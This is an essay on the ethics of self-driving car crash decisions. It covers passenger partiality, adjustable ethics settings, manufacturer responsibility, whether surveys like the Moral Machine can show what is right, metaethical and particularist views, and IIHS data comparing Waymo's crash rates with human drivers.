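A taxi is more like a chauffeur, who owes his passengers care but does not take on their family ties. He should agree if a mother asks him to drive gently because her son is in the back, but refuse if she tells him to hit a cyclist rather than risk any injury to her son. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes a harder case, which the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996. Engineers have to program a self-driving ambulance either always to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it crashes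 into pedestrians, or never to do so. The case for favouring the passenger is far stronger in an ambulance than in a taxi, but it is still doubtful that anyone could justify the first program.

A taxi company also lacks the reason a parent has to protect their child in the car. If its cars favoured passengers, it would be because they had paid for the ride, which is a much weaker reason.

A third comparison is with public equipment such as traffic lights, which nobody thinks should change sooner for an engineer's daughter. One company's software sets the risk for everyone its fleet passes, so there is a strong case for requiring it to be just as impartial, and EU law already forbids a driverless car to put its passengers' lives first. Impartial software can still take extra care with people who are easily hurt. For a taxi, the best answer is probably to combine the last two comparisons, so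 that it owes its passengers a chauffeur's care within limits on risk that are the same for everybody.

### Letting the owner choose

Contissa and colleagues propose a control that would let passengers set a car's priorities. The simplest version has three settings. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others. On the impartial setting it minimises deaths, and on the egoistic setting it always saves its passengers. An owner could extend the egoistic setting to her family, or change the setting when a child gets in.

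Since a real car works with probabilities, they also describe a continuous version. The passenger's life has a weight of *x* and everyone else's 1 − *x*. For each path, the car multiplies the chance of death by the weight of the person at risk, then takes the path with the lower result. Suppose that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. At *x* = 0.6, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for staying on course, so the car stays on course. With equal weights, it would swerve.

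At *x* = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They would let each country decide how selfish a setting may be, and they expect insurers to charge more for the selfish ones. If the control allowed an illegal setting, they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger.

Moderate partiality toward passengers might rarely change what the car does, because a seat belt and a steel body protect them. In an invented version of the opening case, swerving into the parked van has a 1% chance of killing the belted child in the back, and staying in the lane has a 20% chance of killing the child in the road. The car would stay in its lane only if *x* were above about 0.95, which means valuing the passenger's life more than 20 times as highly as the other child's. If the car used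 the weighting of a parent who valued her own child ten times as highly, it would still swerve.

The best-known case for giving every car the same setting comes from Gogoll and Müller's 2017 paper on ethics settings, which Bracanović quotes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that free choice creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish but everyone ends up worse off. An invented example shows how. In every emergency, a car must kill either its one passenger or two people outside. Each person is the passenger in one such emergency, on average, and one of the two people outside in two others. The table shows how many times, on average, one woman's emergencies would kill her, if she could die more than once:

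| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 | 3 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 2 |

Each person is better off with a car that protects her, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses such a car, they are all worse off than if no one had. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require every car to minimise harm to all the people affected.

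The example assumes that everyone is equally often inside a car and outside one. A child who walks to school, or a cyclist who never rides in a car, gains nothing from selfish settings and bears some of the harm they cause. This strengthens the case for a common rule, but it also means that people who nearly always travel by car might rationally vote against it.

The main objection to a mandatory setting is that it could lead to more deaths by putting people off safer cars, as the American surveys suggested. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, answer that governments can give buyers incentives or even compel them. They also fear that people who could choose would program their cars to save people like themselves. The objection applies mainly to private cars, since taxi passengers do not buy the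 car.

Bracanović rejects both personal settings and a mandatory one. Personal settings would let people use strangers merely as a means to their own survival, while a mandatory setting would have the state use them in the same way and take a moral decision away from the individual. He compares the mandatory setting to a hospital that kills one healthy patient to give organs to five others. Even someone who cared only about the number of lives saved might oppose this, because it would make people afraid of hospitals. He prefers cars with no rule for choosing one life over another.

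The hospital comparison is weaker than it looks, because a car that minimises harm does not seek anyone out, and all of its passengers could have a lower risk of dying than in an ordinary car. A car without such a rule still has to steer and brake somehow. The easiest way to carry out Bracanović's proposal is to give the car a standard response, such as braking hard in lane, regardless of who is in danger.

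### Reflex and plan

When a driver swerves into a cyclist to avoid a child, people may excuse her because she had about a second to act. A manufacturer has months to decide how its car should respond, so if lack of time is what excuses the driver, the manufacturer cannot use the same excuse, even if its car makes the same swerve.

Contissa and colleagues reach a similar result in law. They compare a human driver who did not cause the danger with a programmer who wrote the same response into a car. In all three cases the car stays on course:

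| What staying on course does | Human driver | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Kills several pedestrians, where swerving would kill one passer-by | Can be justified, because letting people die differs from killing someone | Doubtful, because the programmer chose the larger number of deaths in advance |
| Kills one pedestrian, where swerving would kill the person in the car | Can be justified by necessity | Depends on whether the country extends necessity to people who are not in danger themselves |
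| Kills several pedestrians, where swerving would kill the person in the car | Can be justified by necessity | Could not be justified in any country |

Contissa and colleagues think the knob would restore the defence of necessity, because the person who chose the setting is also the person in danger. This is the least convincing step in their argument. Necessity requires a present danger, and someone who picks the egoistic setting in a showroom is not in danger. They also refuse to let her rely on the difference between killing and letting die, because she made her choice beforehand. They would need to explain why choosing beforehand rules out that defence but not necessity.

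Much of what drivers do in emergencies is excusable but not justified, meaning that it is wrong but they do not deserve blame for it. In the Leeds simulator, most people crashed when the oncoming car approached at the medium angle, and nobody would blame them. A company that knew this and copied their steering anyway would be building a mistake into its cars.

One reply is that the manufacturer's position is also difficult. It has plenty of time, but it has to choose one policy for millions of situations whose details it cannot know. Nyholm cites two philosophers who doubt that there is much to plan. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash would also be going too fast to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues that in such a crash it is always safest for a properly working car to brake hard without swerving. If Davnall is right, the plan is simple,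 but the manufacturer is still responsible for it.

A learned driving policy is closer to a plan than to a reflex, even though no engineer wrote its responses line by line. A driver's reflex is over before anyone can examine it, but a company can test its policy in thousands of simulated emergencies before the car carries any passengers. Suppose the company finds that the policy steers toward a cyclist in 3% of these emergencies to avoid hitting another car. Nobody had chosen this behaviour before the tests, but if the company then releases the policy unchanged, it has accepted the behaviour just as if an engineer had programmed it.

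The company's responsibility therefore depends on what it knew or could reasonably have found out. It can fairly plead surprise over a combination of events that no sensible test would have included, but not over a child running out from behind a van, or over incidents with school buses in Austin after the school district had reported the first few. Skipping the test does not excuse the company either. This makes a learned policy more like an employee the company has trained and supervised than like a startled driver.

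### From what people prefer to what is right

Surveys cannot settle these disputes alone, because they measure only what people prefer. Most visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to spare the young. To conclude from this that a car should spare the young, we must also assume that a car ought to do whatever most people prefer, and that assumption is false. Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. Even if most people preferred to spare white pedestrians, that would be no reason to program a car to do so.

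LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, finds the same gap in how researchers test software. Researchers who score an algorithm by its distance from average survey answers are measuring how closely it agrees with people, but they call the result ethical performance. LaCroix says they use survey data "as a proxy for moral facts". The philosopher John Harris goes further and calls the Moral Machine useless. By Nyholm's account, Harris thinks societies should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation rather than gut reactions to cartoons.

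The Moral Machine's researchers had already defended their survey by arguing that ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. That argument concerns what people will accept, not what is right. Savulescu and colleagues have a better defence of using public attitudes. Philosophers do not agree on a theory that engineers could program, and their theories rest partly on their own intuitions about cases. Those intuitions come from a small and unusual group and, like the public's, change with the wording of a question. If intuitions count at all, it is hard to see why only philosophers' should.

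They therefore propose to refine public attitudes before using them. Researchers first screen the survey data, removing answers that depend on wording, order or mood, and checking that the sample represents the population and that people had time to think. They also compare what people say with what they do. Citizens' juries and then policymakers test the remaining preferences against the main ethical theories. A preference that most theories reject drops out, however popular it is. One that several theories support gains both legitimacy and justification. Applied to three of the Moral Machine's results, their account of the theories gives roughly this:

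| Preference | Kantian view (equal dignity) | Utilitarian view (most well-being) | Contractualist view (fair agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Not by sacrificing someone who was not involved | Yes | Yes |
| Spare the young | No | Yes | Plausibly, though people's actual choices are more complicated |
| Spare women | No | No | No |

The method works well for deciding whether a person's sex should count, because all three theories agree. It helps least with age, the question people most want settled. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later account of the method, also acknowledges that it is not exactly clear when to change the theory and when to change the intuition.

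The screening also seems too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues regard the Moral Machine's results as fairly robust, partly because written and pictorial versions of the dilemmas produced the same answers. But most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat children and elderly people equally when given that option. By the proposal's own standard, an answer that depends so much on the available choices needs more work before anyone bases policy on it.

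Researchers who adjust people's stated judgements to match their behaviour also risk adding bias back in. Drivers in Portland, for example, stopped later for Black pedestrians, but few of them would have defended this in a survey, so the stated judgement is better than the behaviour in this case.

### What could make a weight correct

Suppose an engineer gives a child's life an extra weight of 0.5, as in the earlier invented example. Whether that weight could be correct, and what data would help to find it, depends on what makes a moral claim true, a question philosophers study in metaethics.

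Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, there may be a fact about whether age matters morally in a collision, and a survey is only evidence of it. Surveying more people helps if their errors are independent. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. A realist should therefore care much less about the size of a training set than about where its errors come from. She would want answers from people who understand the case and have nothing to gain, and agreement between cultures that are unlikely to share a bias. She would also have to accept that a car that matches everyone's answers might still act wrongly.

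On an ideal-attitude view, a weight is correct if people would endorse it after learning the facts, considering every side and thinking clearly, and there is no moral fact beyond that. Savulescu and colleagues borrow a similar standard from John Rawls, whose competent judges are impartial, informed and sympathetic. On this view, forty million quick clicks are at best a starting point. Developers would do better with fewer answers from people who had heard from a trauma surgeon, a cyclist and a bereaved parent, and had answered again a week later. They could also record how answers change as people learn more, and train a model to predict the answers people would finally reach. Nobody can check that prediction, though, because no one is ever fully informed. And if well-informed people in Japan and Latin America still disagreed about how much age should count, the correct weight would differ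 between the two places.

Contractualists look for rules that everyone affected could accept, or that nobody could reasonably reject. They often use Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, a car has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian if it carries on. If it swerves, three passers-by each have a 60% chance of dying. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four has a 22.5% risk of death if the car carries on (0.9/4) and 45% if it swerves (1.8/4), so she should want it to carry on.

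Another contractualist could compare people's complaints one at a time. The pedestrian faces a 90% risk if the car doesn't swerve, and nobody faces more than 60% if it does, so this contractualist would say it should swerve. The philosopher Derek Leben's algorithm, which is based on Rawls's work, gives the same answer, but Contissa and colleagues find it counterintuitive. Contractualists therefore have to resolve this disagreement before their view can guide a car.

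On either version of contractualism, votes are the wrong training data, because a single strong objection could defeat a rule that 90% of people liked. A contractualist needs to know what each rule would do to people in each position, such as how often a cyclist would be hit, how badly she would be hurt, and what she could have done to avoid it. Surveys could still reveal objections that engineers had missed, such as a wheelchair user's reason for being in the road.

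### Rules and cases

All of these views leave room for a general rule that engineers could write down, but particularists doubt that there is one. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. A passenger's wish to arrive quickly is normally a small reason for a car to keep moving. It is a strong reason if she is in labour, and no reason if she is fleeing after attacking someone. Dancy expects that adding exceptions to the rule would never end, because any new circumstance might change how a feature counts.

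If he is right, the weights in the previous sections have a basic flaw. Having a planner add 0.5 for a child in every dilemma makes sense only if being a child always counts in the same direction and by the same amount. A neural network can avoid this restriction by learning that one feature matters only in combination with others, so learning from cases looks like a natural fit for particularism.

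Learned driving policies fit particularism only partly, because a network learns whatever patterns separate its training cases, whether or not they matter morally. LaCroix gives the example of an image classifier that has seen only red apples and mistakes a green one for a pear. Similarly, a network that treats two similar emergencies differently may have detected a morally relevant difference, or it may have responded to an irrelevant one, such as a shadow. The Confucian driving system has a related problem. It looks up cases by the positions of the vehicles, so it could retrieve three scenes with the same layout and miss the fact that made one of them morally different. Particularists also rely on good judgement in new situations, where a learned policy has the least relevant training. Nyholm quotes Nassim JafariNaimi's warning that principles which solve experimental dilemmas may fail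 in similar real ones, and the warning applies equally to a network trained on such dilemmas.

A person in the road could also object that a company exposing her to serious risk owes her a reason that she can inspect and dispute. If the car's choice came from a network trained on thousands of cases, the company may have no reason to give her. It should therefore use rules that it can publish.

A particularist can accept the first part of this. She agrees that there are reasons but denies that they must take the form of general rules. "The car moved left because the cyclist had begun to wobble" is a good reason, and a court could test it against the video. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes software that works somewhat like this, though not for driving. It records, in 20 steps, where an intuition conflicts with a principle, which reasons support each option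 and how it reached its final judgement. Its developers claim only that people can inspect, challenge and revise its reasons, not that it finds moral truth.

The explanation given for a car's action has to be the actual reason for it, but the Alpamayo models' paths hardly depended on the explanations they generated. A 20-step procedure also seems unlikely to finish in the second before an impact. It would be more useful months earlier, when engineers and the public could use it to work through difficult cases and decide which responses to allow.

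Published rules also make cars easier to predict, an advantage that particularists tend to underrate. Cyclists, for example, decide where to ride partly by predicting what cars will do, and this would be harder if cars handled every situation case by case, even if they did so well. It would be reasonable to fix a few limits by rule, such as minimum distances and speed limits near schools, and let a learned policy respond to context only by taking more care than the rules require.

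### Fewer crashes, stranger crashes

Some people would ask only whether the cars crash less than human drivers do. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

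In those years companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often did not report minor crashes. To make the two comparable, the researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For Waymo's driverless cars they kept 64 of 372 crashes, including doubtful ones. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

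Errors in deciding which crashes to count are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Waymo would have had about 203 crashes at the human rate, so the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of its 308 dismissed crashes to account for the whole gap. Across all companies, police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers dismissed. If the same share of Waymo's dismissed crashes should have counted, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

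There are more serious limits:

- Waymo supplied its own mileage, and the comparison excludes motorways.
- The human figures cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo did not operate. About 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.
- The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes, its rate was 3% higher.
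- The data end in 2024, before the collisions in Santa Monica and the problems with school buses.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer "on a limited scale". The cars crash less often than human drivers, but those drivers include drunk, tired and distracted people, so the comparison sets a lower standard than the attentive driver in Waymo's own models.

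The study is inconclusive for people outside the car. Waymo had one crash involving a pedestrian and three involving cyclists. Its rate for cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but the true figure could be anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. If Waymo hit cyclists half as often as people do, researchers would need roughly 450 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

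Human drivers crash about 3.2 times as often as Waymo's cars, so Waymo's crashes could be 3.2 times as harmful on average before the total harm was the same. Suppose that a crash becomes ten times as harmful when the car responds in a way a person would not, such as by dragging someone who is under it. By a rough calculation, this would have to happen in about 24% of Waymo's crashes to cancel the benefit of having fewer crashes. Nothing in the public record suggests a share anywhere near that. If the only choice were between Waymo's fleet and ordinary drivers, the fleet would be better overall, even if it occasionally caused a crash that no attentive person would have caused.

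However, total injuries can fall while some groups are injured more often. If a fleet prevented 100 injuries to people in cars and caused ten more to cyclists, there would be 90 fewer injuries, but the cyclists could fairly object that they were bearing extra risk so that other people could travel more safely. A contractualist would take that objection seriously, which is one reason to publish crash rates separately for cyclists, children and elderly people. Teoh and colleagues point out that the overall benefit could also shrink if cheap taxis put more cars on the road.

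In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting how many people human drivers kill. He is right that a single bad crash is a poor reason to ban a safer car, but a good average does not excuse a failure that the company could have prevented. A surgeon whose patients die less often than other surgeons' still has to answer for leaving a swab inside one of them.

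A company can usually improve both how often its cars crash and what they do afterwards. Cruise's recall changed what its cars did after a collision without making them more likely to crash. Making such changes early could also help preserve public confidence. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, Cruise's in San Francisco and one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. If the same happened to a service that crashed a third as often as people do, many of its passengers would go back to driving themselves, and more of them would crash.
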